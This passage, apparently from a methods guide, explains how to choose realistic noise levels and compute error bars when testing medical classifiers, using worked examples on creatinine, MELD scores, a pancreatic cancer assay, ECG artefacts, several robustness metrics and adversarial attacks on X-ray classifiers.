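| Milan model | Basis of the limit | Tests it suits, according to Ćelap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effect of the error on patients' outcomes | Tests with a central role and fixed decision limits, such as glucose and troponin |
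| 2 | Within-person biological variation | Substances that the body keeps stable, such as creatinine and haemoglobin |
| 3 | Best performance that current technology can achieve | The remainder, mainly urine tests |

Model 1 has a direct and an indirect form. The direct form, 1a, requires a trial that randomises patients to versions of the same test with different precision. *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, by Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes this as the ideal but notes that such trials need many patients and that the technology may change before they finish. The indirect form, 1b, usually simulates the error and counts how many diagnoses or treatment decisions change. A noise test of a medical classifier is essentially a 1b study in which a model's decision replaces a laboratory cut-off.

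Under Model 2, the usual convention is that analytical variation should be at most half the within-person variation. The total is then at most √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 times the within-person variation alone. A more precise analyser would reduce the total only slightly, because nearly all the remaining variation comes from the patient.

### Converting between units

Suppose creatinine has a mean of 1.0 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 0.4 mg/dL across patients, with analytical variation of 3% and within-person variation of 5%. These figures are illustrative, and an investigator should replace them with published or local values. The combined variation is √(3² + 5²), or 5.8%. At the mean, this is 0.058 mg/dL, or 0.15 standard deviations across patients. Noise of 0.5 standard deviations is 0.2 mg/dL, about 3.4 times this ordinary variation.

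That ratio holds only near the mean. For a patient with a creatinine of 0.6 mg/dL, ordinary variation is 0.035 mg/dL, so noise of 0.2 mg/dL is nearly six times as large. At 4.0 mg/dL, a value typical of severe kidney disease, the same noise is slightly smaller than the ordinary variation of 0.23 mg/dL. A fixed amount of noise is therefore largest, relative to ordinary variation, for the patients with the healthiest kidneys. Making the noise proportional to the creatinine value avoids this problem.

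The test data already contain one dose of ordinary error. Call the standard deviation of that error e. The variance of the recorded values is the variance of the true values plus e². In a laboratory with k times the error, it would be the variance of the true values plus k²e². The difference is (k² − 1)e², so the investigator should add noise with a standard deviation of e√(k² − 1):

| Laboratory to simulate (k) | Noise to add |
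|---|---|
| 1 (the same as in the data) | None |
| 1.5 | 1.12e |
| 2 | 1.73e |
| 3 | 2.83e |

Adding one full dose of e simulates a laboratory with 1.41 times the error, so a test labelled "normal laboratory variation" is harsher than the label implies if it adds that much. Researchers outside machine learning have long made the same oversight. *Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Smith, Shinkins and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of how measurement error affects medical decisions and similar outcomes. Only a handful removed the known error from their starting values, by the same subtraction of variances. The others generally treated the recorded values as true or didn't discuss the question.

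The rule also works for one part of the variation at a time. To simulate an analyser with twice the analytical variation, 6% instead of 3%, the investigator adds noise of √(6² − 3²), or 5.2%. The total variation rises only from 5.8% to 7.8%, because the variation within patients is unchanged. An analyser would need a coefficient of variation of about 20%, nearly seven times the stated 3%, to produce the effect of "0.5 SD" at the mean creatinine.

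Bias should have its own level, separate from that of random error. In the error model that Smith and colleagues give as typical, the measured value is the true value, plus a random error proportional to the true value, plus a fixed bias. An investigator can vary the random error and the bias independently, and should report both.

### When a daily fluctuation is noise

Whether a noise test should include biological variation depends on what the model predicts. Chronic kidney disease does not appear or resolve within a day, so for a model that detects it, a slight change in a patient's creatinine from one day to the next is noise and should not change the answer.

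For a model that warns of dangerously low blood glucose, only the sensor's error counts as noise, because the model must track the patient's current glucose level. If the investigator also added biological variation, the simulated patient's glucose might fall to a dangerous level while the label remained "safe", and the test would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

Noise levels need particular care when a model uses trends. Doctors commonly diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. In a patient with stable kidneys and a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, ordinary variation gives the difference between two results a standard deviation of √2 × 0.058, or 0.082 mg/dL. A false rise of 0.3 mg/dL would occur in about one in 7,000 pairs. If the investigator added noise of "0.5 SD" to both results, a false rise that large would occur in about 15% of pairs.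 A model could therefore do badly on such a test and still work well in every hospital that used it.

Where the right choice is unclear, repeat measurements of the same patients (test-retest data) show how much the inputs vary when the condition doesn't.

### From input noise to score noise

The harm from an input error depends on how much weight the model gives that input. For a linear score, s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, an error eᵢ in input xᵢ changes the score by wᵢeᵢ. The variance of the score noise is therefore

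τ² = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in input i, and the second sum runs over every pair of inputs. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero.

Suppose the score in the running example combines age, creatinine and systolic blood pressure. Within each group of patients, the three inputs are independent and have the standard deviations used above (15 years, 0.4 mg/dL and 18 mmHg). The weights in the table then give the score a standard deviation of about 1, as before.

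| Input | Weight | Ordinary error | Effect on score | Error of 0.5 SD | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 per year | 0 | 0 | 7.5 years | 0.30 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 per mg/dL | 0.058 mg/dL | 0.09 | 0.2 mg/dL | 0.30 |
| Blood pressure | 0.03 per mmHg | 9 mmHg | 0.27 | 9 mmHg | 0.27 |
| Total score noise (τ) | | | 0.28 | | 0.50 |

Adding ordinary error to the inputs lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.89 and raises the number of missed patients from 50 to about 57 per 1,000 with the disease. Adding the blanket level of noise instead lowers the AUC to 0.87 and raises the number missed to about 71. More than a third of the variance this noise adds to the score comes from errors in age that would never happen.

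The clinic can also use the realistic version to decide which measurement to improve. Blood pressure accounts for about 90% of the variance of the ordinary score noise, so a more precise creatinine analyser would make almost no difference. Averaging two blood pressure readings with independent errors would reduce τ from 0.28 to 0.21.

Covariance terms matter when one cause, such as a diluted sample, disturbs several inputs, because the errors can then reinforce or cancel one another.

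The formula is exact for any linear score, including the log-odds from a logistic regression but not the probability. For a smooth nonlinear model, an investigator can replace each weight with the slope of the score at the patient's own values. This works well for small errors, but τ then differs from patient to patient. The slope method fails for decision trees, where an error changes the score only if it moves a value across a split. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, suggest using Monte Carlo simulation to carry laboratory uncertainty through nonlinear models. The investigator draws many noisy versions of each patient's inputs, runs the model on all of them and takes the standard deviation of the scores.

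### A liver score with realistic laboratory error

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) is a simple formula that helps decide who receives a liver transplant first. Its inputs are bilirubin, creatinine and the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly blood clots. In its classic form,

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

with bilirubin and creatinine in mg/dL. The logarithms convert proportional errors into constant ones, so a 3% error in creatinine moves the score by about 0.29 points whether the true value is 1.5 or 3.0. The formula also has limits. As Guideline Central's *MELD Calculator (for ages 12 and older)* explains, any input below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

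Andersen, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables*, collected 6,093 consecutive MELD scores and the laboratory results used to calculate them. They added Gaussian noise to all three inputs and recalculated the scores at two noise levels, the "desirable" analytical variation derived from biological variation and the analytical variation of their own laboratory. They repeated the simulation on an artificial dataset designed to represent the worst case.

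At the desirable level of variation, about 56 of 6,093 patients' scores (0.92%) moved by at least one point. In the worst-case dataset, 3.26% did. But about 335 patients (5.5%) changed risk category. The local laboratory's variation caused fewer changes.

Six times as many scores changed category as moved by a point, because a score close to a boundary needs to move only a little to cross it. With a boundary at 20, a shift from 19.9 to 20.1 changes the category but is only a fifth of a point. Both results can be correct only if the study measured the shifts before rounding, because a rounded score cannot cross a boundary without moving by a whole point.

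A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. If the shifts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, 0.92% of them would exceed one point, and the average shift, ignoring direction, would be 0.31 points. The share of scores that cross a boundary is approximately this average multiplied by the share of patients per point of score at the boundaries. For 5.5% of scores to cross, about 18% of patients would have to fall in one-point bands around the boundaries, which is plausible for a score with several categories.

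The formula's limits probably explain part of the gap between the real patients and the worst case. If a patient has a creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL, an error of 3% or even 30% makes no difference, because the formula raises the value to 1. The effect of a laboratory error therefore depends on the patients as well as the formula. In a 2026 article in the journal of NFKK, the Nordic federation for clinical chemistry, Andersen reported that complex interactions between the inputs made it hard to predict the effect of a change in laboratory quality, and recommended simulation, especially for complex models and those whose algorithm is not available.

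Andersen and colleagues concluded that the usual specifications were acceptable for every use of MELD. That seems reasonable for ranking patients on a waiting list, where a shift of a fraction of a point rarely matters. It is less clearly reasonable for decisions based on risk category, since about one patient in 18 changed category.

The conclusion also applies only to random error within one laboratory. Differences between laboratories can be much larger. In *Interlaboratory variability in assessment of the model of end-stage liver disease score*, Lisman, Van Leeuwen and colleagues sent samples from 15 transplant candidates to seven European laboratories. The highest and lowest scores for the same patient differed by 4.8 points on average. *Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* compares two chemical methods for measuring creatinine and reports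 one patient who scored 31 with one and 35 with the other. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* warns that INR differences of only 0.2 to 0.3 can change a patient's priority. By the formula above, a rise in INR from 2.0 to 2.3 adds about 1.6 points.

Some of these errors also depend on the other inputs. In *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation*, high bilirubin distorted the creatinine measurement enough to change many patients' MELD scores meaningfully. Independent noise cannot reproduce this at any level, because the error is concentrated in patients with severe jaundice. A test that covers only random analytical variation can therefore support a claim about routine imprecision, but not one about moving the model to another laboratory.

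### A cancer test with measured assay variation

Investigators developing a new test may have no published figures for its variation, but they can measure it themselves. Hinestrosa, Sears and colleagues (2023) did this in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* for a test that detects early pancreatic cancer. The test uses logistic regression to combine measurements of seven proteins into a score. The proteins come from extracellular vesicles, tiny particles that cells release into the blood. They trained the model on data from 105 patients with early-stage disease and 545 controls, and the threshold gave a specificity of 91%.

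For each protein, the team calculated the coefficient of variation within each patient and averaged it across patients. They then altered the data at random. In 68% of cases the change was at most one coefficient of variation, up or down, and in the other 32% it was between one and two. They produced 100 perturbed datasets this way.

| Measure | Original data | Average of 100 perturbed datasets | Lowest of the 100 |
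|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 92.7% | 89.6% |
| Sensitivity, stage I only | 94.9% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Specificity | 91.0% | 89.4% | 87.7% |

The noise level here has a clear meaning because it comes from the assay, with a separate value for each protein. The AUC hardly changed. Specificity fell more than overall sensitivity, adding about 16 false alarms per 1,000 people without cancer. The drop in specificity may be the more important result for a screening test.

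The test was easier than real life in two ways. First, no error exceeded two coefficients of variation. If the changes were spread evenly within each band, their standard deviation was 0.99 coefficients of variation, so the typical size was right and only the extremes were missing. But if errors were normal and independent, about 28% of samples would have at least one of the seven proteins beyond the two-coefficient limit. Second, the team varied each measurement separately, although all seven proteins pass through the same extraction step and a poor extraction could affect them together.

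Another concern is that the team perturbed only the data used to build the model, not the independent validation group of 113 people. They also used robustness to this noise as one criterion for choosing the final model, so the result partly reflects that choice. The reported percentages don't quite match the stated sample, either. The training set had 39 patients with stage I cancer, and no whole number out of 39 gives 85.7%. The highest and lowest published sensitivities would all fit 49 patients with stage I cancer and 76 with stage II, instead of 39 and 66. If the perturbed datasets contained a different group of patients, the differences from the original figures are only approximate.

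On the other hand, the original measurements already contained the usual assay variation, so the perturbed datasets represent an assay with about 1.4 times that variation. This is a somewhat harder test than the paper implies.

### One level for every kind of ECG noise

Choosing a noise level for signals requires evidence about the particular artefact as well as the device. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from whichever ECG leads are available. They added baseline wander, mains interference and muscle noise, raising each from zero to the full amplitude of the ECG. They marked one level as clinically relevant, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, where the noise has about 0.32 times the amplitude of the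 signal. The AUC fell only marginally at that level.

The 10 dB figure came from a 2024 paper by Atanasoski, Petrović and colleagues on removing muscle noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar figure for baseline wander or mains interference and used 10 dB for all three to keep the evaluation consistent. This makes the curves easy to compare, but only the muscle noise level is based on evidence. Different types of noise can also do different amounts of damage at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Mohd Apandi and colleagues found that electrode motion was more damaging than baseline wander, but Li and colleagues did not include electrode motion.

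It is also uncertain whether the marked point really represents 10 dB. The appendix describes noise scaled to the ECG's peak-to-peak height, which is much larger than its average amplitude. Suppose that an ECG is 1.6 mV from peak to peak and has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.2 mV. A ratio of 0.32 then gives mains interference of 0.51 mV. Depending on the definitions, this could be any of four levels:

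| What 0.51 mV describes | Signal power from the height of the heartbeat | Signal power averaged over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Full height of the interference wave | 10 dB | 1 dB |
| Half its height | 4 dB | −5 dB |

Most of these definitions would make the test harder than the label suggests, which would make the network's result more impressive. But a reader cannot compare the result with a hospital's own recordings without knowing which definition was used.

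The training method probably helped the network as well. During training, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise at 0.1 to 0.8 times the signal amplitude, along with slow baseline wander over the same range. The point at 0.32 is well within that range, and the simulated wander in the test was similar to the wander used in training. The MedMNIST-C experiment showed for images that networks gain most on the kinds of corruption they were trained on. A more informative test would measure each artefact separately in recordings from the intended device, then test the network at the artefact's typical level and at its level in the worst few per cent of recordings.

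### Three levels worth testing

A degradation curve is easier to interpret if reference points are marked on its horizontal axis. Three are usually enough. The creatinine figures here are again illustrative.

| Level | What it covers | Creatinine | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Variation in a clinic that meets its specifications | No added noise; total variation 5.8% | Typical noise in recordings from the intended device |
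| Poor but accepted | The worst inputs that clinicians still act on | Analyser with twice the usual variation: add 5.2% | The noisiest recordings that cardiologists still interpret |
| Beyond intended use | Inputs that the instructions or laboratory rules exclude | Sample that fails the laboratory's acceptance rules | A detached electrode |

The routine level usually needs little or no added noise, since ordinary test data already contain routine noise. Data from a research laboratory with a stricter protocol than the clinic's are an exception. In *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues ask developers to document their analytical methods, instruments and biological variability, according to Li and Plebani. A developer who follows the checklist will have most of the numbers the routine level requires.

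The poor-but-accepted level depends on how much error medical practice accepts, and can't be inferred from the lowest error a laboratory can achieve. Horvath and colleagues describe INR meters that patients use at home to adjust their dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The meters are less precise than laboratory tests, but in trials, patients who monitored and managed their own treatment had fewer clots and deaths and no more harm from bleeding, probably because they measured more often. A model that uses INR should therefore handle results from such meters if its users will enter them.

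This level should also include the systematic differences doctors already tolerate between laboratories. Al-Saeedi, Yassein and colleagues found that German laboratories gave MELD scores that were not comparable, despite mandatory quality checks (*Impact of Inter-Laboratory Variability on Model of End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) Score Calculation*, 2016). So the fact that laboratories pass quality checks is weak evidence that a model will receive the same inputs everywhere. A test at this level could shift each result by the largest difference between laboratories currently in use, then add the random error.

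When inputs fall outside the intended use, the size of the measurement error often no longer describes the problem well. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a sample taken soon afterwards can look reassuring even though the kidneys have failed, and the measurement may be perfectly accurate. MELD's rules therefore set creatinine to 4.0 mg/dL if the patient has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. Some hospitals add a human check. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which a laboratory physician validated 7,270 scores over six years. For inputs like these, a test should check whether the system detects the problem, as well as how far its accuracy falls.

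These landmarks change how to interpret the usual grid of ten noise levels, from 0.1 to 1 standard deviations. For creatinine, the poor-but-accepted level is reached with only 0.13 standard deviations of added noise at the mean, so nine of the ten steps exceed it. For blood pressure, the noise added at the fifth step, 0.5 standard deviations, only doubles the variance already present in a single reading.

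## Running the test and putting error bars on it

The result of a noise test depends partly on which patients are in the test set and which random errors the computer draws, both of which are subject to chance. A computer can draw another million errors overnight, but recruiting even a hundred more patients may take a year. Error bars that reflect only the random draws can be narrow and still be a poor guide to how the model will perform on new patients.

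### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, every preprocessing step and the decision threshold. An investigator who re-tunes the threshold at each noise level will hide a loss that a clinic with a single threshold would suffer.
2. Before running anything, write down the noise levels, the main performance measure and the largest acceptable loss. For example, sensitivity may fall by at most 3 percentage points at the "poor but accepted" level.
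3. Run the model once on the unaltered inputs and store every patient's score and decision.
4. Draw noise many times for each patient and run the model on every noisy copy. Reuse the same draws at each level, multiplied by the size of the noise, so that a lucky draw does not put a bump in the curve.
5. Compare each noisy result with the same patient's clean result, then average over the draws to get one number per patient.
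6. Resample the patients. Pick patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each patient brings along the clean result and all the noisy ones, and a patient with several images brings them all. Recalculate the loss, repeat a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
7. Compare the unfavourable end of the interval, rather than the average loss, with the limit from step 2.

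To simulate a bias that affects a whole batch, such as a miscalibrated analyser, the investigator must change step 4 so that every patient receives the same shift in a given draw. Resampling patients doesn't capture the differences between analysers, so the investigator should report the results for small and large shifts separately.

### Why extra draws do not replace patients

Suppose a classifier detects 95 of 100 patients with the disease. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 89% to 98% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. If an investigator then adds noise to each patient's inputs 1,000 times and no decision changes, the test produces 100,000 results, of which 95,000 are detections. A formula that treats these results as independent gives an interval of 94.9% to 95.1%.

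That interval is wrong because the same five patients account for all 5,000 misses. The next 100 patients might include two like them or ten, and more draws on the first 100 can't show which, so the correct interval is still 89% to 98%.

When noise does change some decisions, extra draws help a little. Let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier detects patient i under noise. With n patients and R draws for each, the variance of the estimated sensitivity is

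Var(pᵢ)/n + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nR)

Extra draws shrink only the second term. In the running example with score noise of τ = 0.3, Var(pᵢ) is 0.036 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.019, so even infinitely many draws would remove only about a third of the variance that remains with one draw per patient.

### Comparing patients with themselves

Noise of τ = 0.3 lowers the sensitivity in the running example from 95.0% to 94.2%. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, the classifier misses about 17 whom it detected on clean inputs, and detects about 9 whom it had missed. The other 974 get the same decision both times, so they add nothing to the change measured in a paired comparison. If the investigator instead tested one group on clean inputs and a different group on noisy ones, chance differences between the groups would add to the uncertainty.

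The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 100 patients with the disease (or two groups of 100 in the last row).

| | 1 draw each | 20 draws each | 1,000 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity under noise | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Change in sensitivity, same patients | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change in sensitivity, separate groups | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Draws help most in the paired comparison, where they cut the standard error by almost half. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the first 20 draws.

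The number of draws per patient can decide whether a model passes. If the observed loss equals the true loss of 0.8 points, the interval with 20 draws per patient runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 2.5, which is within the 3-point limit. With one draw per patient, it extends to a loss of 3.9 points, so a test of the same model on the same patients would not show that it meets the limit. Measuring the change to within one point either way would take about 320 patients with the disease at 20 draws each, about 1,000 at one draw each, or about 3,200 in each of two separate groups.

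### When no decision changes

Noise may sometimes flip a decision even if no flips appear in the test. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero flips in 100 draws is still compatible with a flip rate of up to about 3%.

The right n depends on the claim. For a single patient, 1,000 draws without a flip give an upper bound of about 0.3% on that patient's flip rate. But if 100 patients each go through 1,000 draws without a flip, the investigator can't divide 3 by 100,000 and apply the result to future patients. Up to 3% of future patients could still be of a kind the sample missed. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this, because resampling 100 patients with no flips always gives zero flips and an interval of zero width.

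### Retraining at every noise level

Chuah and colleagues addressed a different question in their 2022 framework, because they retrained their autism classifiers on each of the 1,000 noisy datasets at each noise level. They built six classifiers, each using five of 24 metabolites, with data from 159 children, 83 with autism and 76 without. They added the noise before splitting the data into training and test groups.

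A hospital that has already bought a classifier needs to know how well that classifier will perform under noise, and one retrained on the noisy data can do much better. Suppose the score in the running example is the sum of two equally informative, independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the first then picks up added noise with a standard deviation of 2. The fixed classifier still weights both measurements equally, and its AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.77. A retrained classifier relies more on the second measurement and reaches 0.84.

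The framework has two other parts. Before adding noise, Chuah and colleagues used a series of statistical tests to pick out the metabolites most likely to be informative, and 11 of the 24 passed. They expected classifiers that relied on other metabolites to be more fragile. They also repeated the split into training and test groups 1,000 times without noise to see how much accuracy depended on which children were in each group.

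| Classifier | Inputs among the 11 (of 5) | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, Gaussian noise of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 5 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Neural network | 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Partial least squares | 4 | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Random forest | 2 | 91.7% | 84.7% |

The random forest was the most fragile, but the choice of inputs may not be the reason. It had only 16 trees, which Chuah and colleagues acknowledge made it prone to fitting noise. The support vector machine and partial least squares used the same five metabolites, but only partial least squares lost accuracy.

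The four classifiers that lost almost no accuracy are harder to explain, because random error as large as the whole spread between children should make even a retrained classifier less accurate. One possible reason is that the printed algorithm draws one value per metabolite and adds it to the entire column. If the program did this literally, each metabolite's values shifted by the same amount for every child, and standardising the data afterwards removed most of the shift.

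Replacement noise had a much clearer effect, a nearly linear loss of about 4 points per 10% of values replaced. Chuah and colleagues suggest using this relationship to estimate how much error a dataset can tolerate. A classifier that starts at 93.8% would fall to 80%, a common minimum for clinical use, when about 32% of the values are random.

Even 1,000 corruptions do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. The accuracies match whole numbers of correct classifications in a test set of 48 children, about 30% of the total, so 93.8% is 45 of 48. The confidence interval for that result is 83% to 98%, which covers the clean accuracy of all six classifiers.

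### A bound on the Brier score

Three newer measures keep the model fixed. Levene and Harris (2026) propose one in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. It is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

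Their measure, θ-robustness, is the smallest number θ that satisfies

P(Brier score under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, θ is the level that the Brier score stays below in 95% of noise draws. To estimate it, an investigator adds Gaussian noise to the test set, calculates the fixed model's Brier score on all the patients together, repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile. Levene and Harris scale the noise to each feature's standard deviation, round the result for whole-number features and add no noise to categorical features. They raise the noise from 0 to 1 standard deviation in steps of 0.01, at each step divide θ by the Brier score on the clean data, and fit an S-shaped curve to these ratios.

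They tested small neural networks on two public medical datasets. These are the results with noise in every numerical value; the last row comes from the fitted curves.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no added noise | 85.3% | 97.2% |
| Brier score, no added noise | 0.106 | 0.020 |
| Noise at which θ is twice the clean score | Above 1 SD | 0.30 SD |
| θ at noise of 1 SD | 0.205 | 0.105 |

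θ rises by similar amounts in the two models, about 0.085 for the breast cancer model and 0.099 for the heart disease model. As a multiple of the clean score, the breast cancer model's θ rises about fivefold, while the heart disease model's doesn't quite double. Dividing by the clean score makes a model look more fragile if it was more accurate to begin with. Even at the highest noise level, the breast cancer model is still about as good as the heart disease model is on clean data.

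The heart disease model also had an easier test. It received noise on only 9 of its 28 inputs, because the other 19 weren't numerical, while the breast cancer model received noise on all 30 of its inputs.

Levene and Harris also rank their datasets with an index that compares the shapes of the curves after removing their heights. This index is not a safe way to compare models. It ranks a model of cancer deaths by calendar year first of five, although the model's θ had already reached 17.6 times the clean value at noise of 0.41 standard deviations.

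The 95% in the definition refers to noise draws on one fixed set of patients. It does not mean that 95% of patients have an error below θ, and it does not account for variation in which patients were sampled. In a large test set, the errors of individual patients average out, so nearly every draw gives the same Brier score and θ is almost equal to the mean. A bound that holds for future patients requires resampling the patients as well as the noise.

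### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer when random noise of a stated kind disturbs an input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the probability that the answer stays the same, f(x′) = f(x), where f(x) is the model's answer for input x and x′ is a noisy copy of x.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to PathMNIST, a set of images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Its formula instead gives the probability that f(x′) = y, where y is the true label, so it counts correct answers. But the text beneath the formula describes the measure as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". The same mismatch appears in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the benchmark whose protocol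 the study followed.

The two versions agree only for inputs that the model classifies correctly without noise. In the running example with τ = 0.3, 94.2% of decisions for patients with the disease are correct under noise, but 97.4% are unchanged. A model that gives every patient the same answer scores 100% on unchanged answers, no matter how many are wrong. Counting correct answers, however, mixes errors that noise causes with errors that the model makes anyway.

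The ambiguity affects how to read the PathMNIST results. The table gives the probabilistic robustness, in per cent, of two standard networks under some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Defocus | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Brighter | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| Darker | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Colour saturation | 77.0 | 76.9 |

ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. If 77.0% is the share of correct answers, changes in saturation lowered its accuracy by 13.7 points, and the share of unchanged answers could be anything from 68% to 86%. If 77.0% is the share of unchanged answers, changes in saturation altered 23% of its answers. The paper compares these figures directly with clean accuracy, which makes sense only if they count correct answers, so the formula is probably the better guide. On either reading, motion blur did by far the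 most damage, and ResNet-50 had no consistent advantage despite its higher clean accuracy.

When failures are common, the investigator only has to draw noise and count failures to estimate the measure. Rare failures take many more draws. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million draws takes 3 million draws without one. Zhao lists several faster methods, including multi-level splitting, which keeps the draws that come closest to causing a failure and uses them as starting points for further draws. If one draw in ten passes each of six stages, the failure rate is 1 in 10⁶, and estimating it takes only thousands of draws.

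### Choosing between models

Developers often end up with several models that perform about equally well on a small validation set. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) introduces a way to choose one using noise. The Perturbation Validation Framework makes 100 noisy versions of the validation set, each with seven noisy copies of every patient's data, and scores every model on each version without retraining. It then selects the model with the highest 25th-percentile score.

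The 25th percentile is less cautious than it sounds because it protects only against unlucky noise. Averaging over seven copies of each patient cuts the random variation between versions by a factor of about 2.6, so the 25th percentile is usually close to the average. In practice the method mostly selects the model with the best average performance under noise.

To test the framework, the investigators divided two public datasets into groups of 100 patients and made five splits of each group. In every split, the framework and ordinary validation each picked one of 100 small decision trees, and the investigators compared the two picks on the remaining patients in the dataset. The main measure was how many true cases a clinic that could treat only a tenth of its patients would find by following the model, relative to choosing patients at random.

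| | Framework better | Ordinary validation better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer data (30 comparisons) | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Breast cancer data (25 comparisons) | 13 | 5 | 7 |

These results are encouraging but weak. Leaving out ties, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about 10% of the time. The comparisons also share patients. The table shows results at the noise level that gave the framework its largest lead, which was 0.01 standard deviations for the cervical data and 0.2 to 0.3 for the breast data. A developer would not know that level in advance. In simulations with 50 patients and poorly separated groups, the framework picked the right model in only 42 to 65 more of 5,000 attempts than ordinary validation did, a difference of about 1 percentage point.

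One result shows why the noise needs a clinical basis. When the investigators used the F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct), the best noise level for the cervical data was one millionth of a standard deviation. Noise that small can hardly affect a decision tree. The test also changed each categorical entry with a probability of 10%, which probably accounts for any benefit.

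An appendix to the paper contains a proof that, as the number of noisy versions grows, a model's score converges to a value that still depends on the validation set. The score approaches the value for the whole population only if the number of patients grows too.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

The tests so far all use random noise. In an adversarial test, the investigator instead searches for the most damaging change within a size limit, usually by calculating how changing each pixel affects the model's error, then shifting every pixel in the direction that increases it. These changes can severely reduce accuracy even when they are too small to see.

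A linear score shows why. Suppose an image has d pixels, each with weight w. Independent random errors with standard deviation ε partly cancel, so they produce score noise of only wε√d. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by wεd, which is √d times as much, or 224 times for a 224 × 224 image. Random noise that produces a negligible τ of 0.01 in the running example would correspond to a worst-case shift of 2.24, more than the distance between the average scores of patients with and without the disease. Real networks are not linear and their weights are unequal, so the ratio varies, but it is usually large.

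Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, observed this gap in classifiers of chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Two kinds of attack that changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range reversed 93% to 100% of the correct decisions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3% barely affected the predictions for clean images. The noise also tended to undo the attacks, and the researchers used this effect to detect attacked images. Detection probably worked so well partly because their attacks stopped as soon as the decision changed, leaving the image just across the threshold.

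*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) gives a full degradation curve for worst-case noise. The network classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal, and the test set had 50 images of each class, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The noise level ε is the largest change to any pixel, as a fraction of the intensity range.

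| ε | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 83% to 93% |
| 0.021 | 62.0% | 54% to 70% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% | 56% to 72% |
| 0.086 | 54.0% | 46% to 62% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% | 35% to 51% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% | 27% to 42% |

The interval in the first row is recalculated because the paper gives the clean result an interval of zero width, and 150 images can't measure accuracy exactly. The paper also describes the decline as monotonic, although accuracy rises from 62% to 64% at the second step, a difference of three images that is well within the error bars. The curve falls most steeply between 0 and 0.021, where there are no measurements, so it can't show how small an attack would have been enough to cause that drop.

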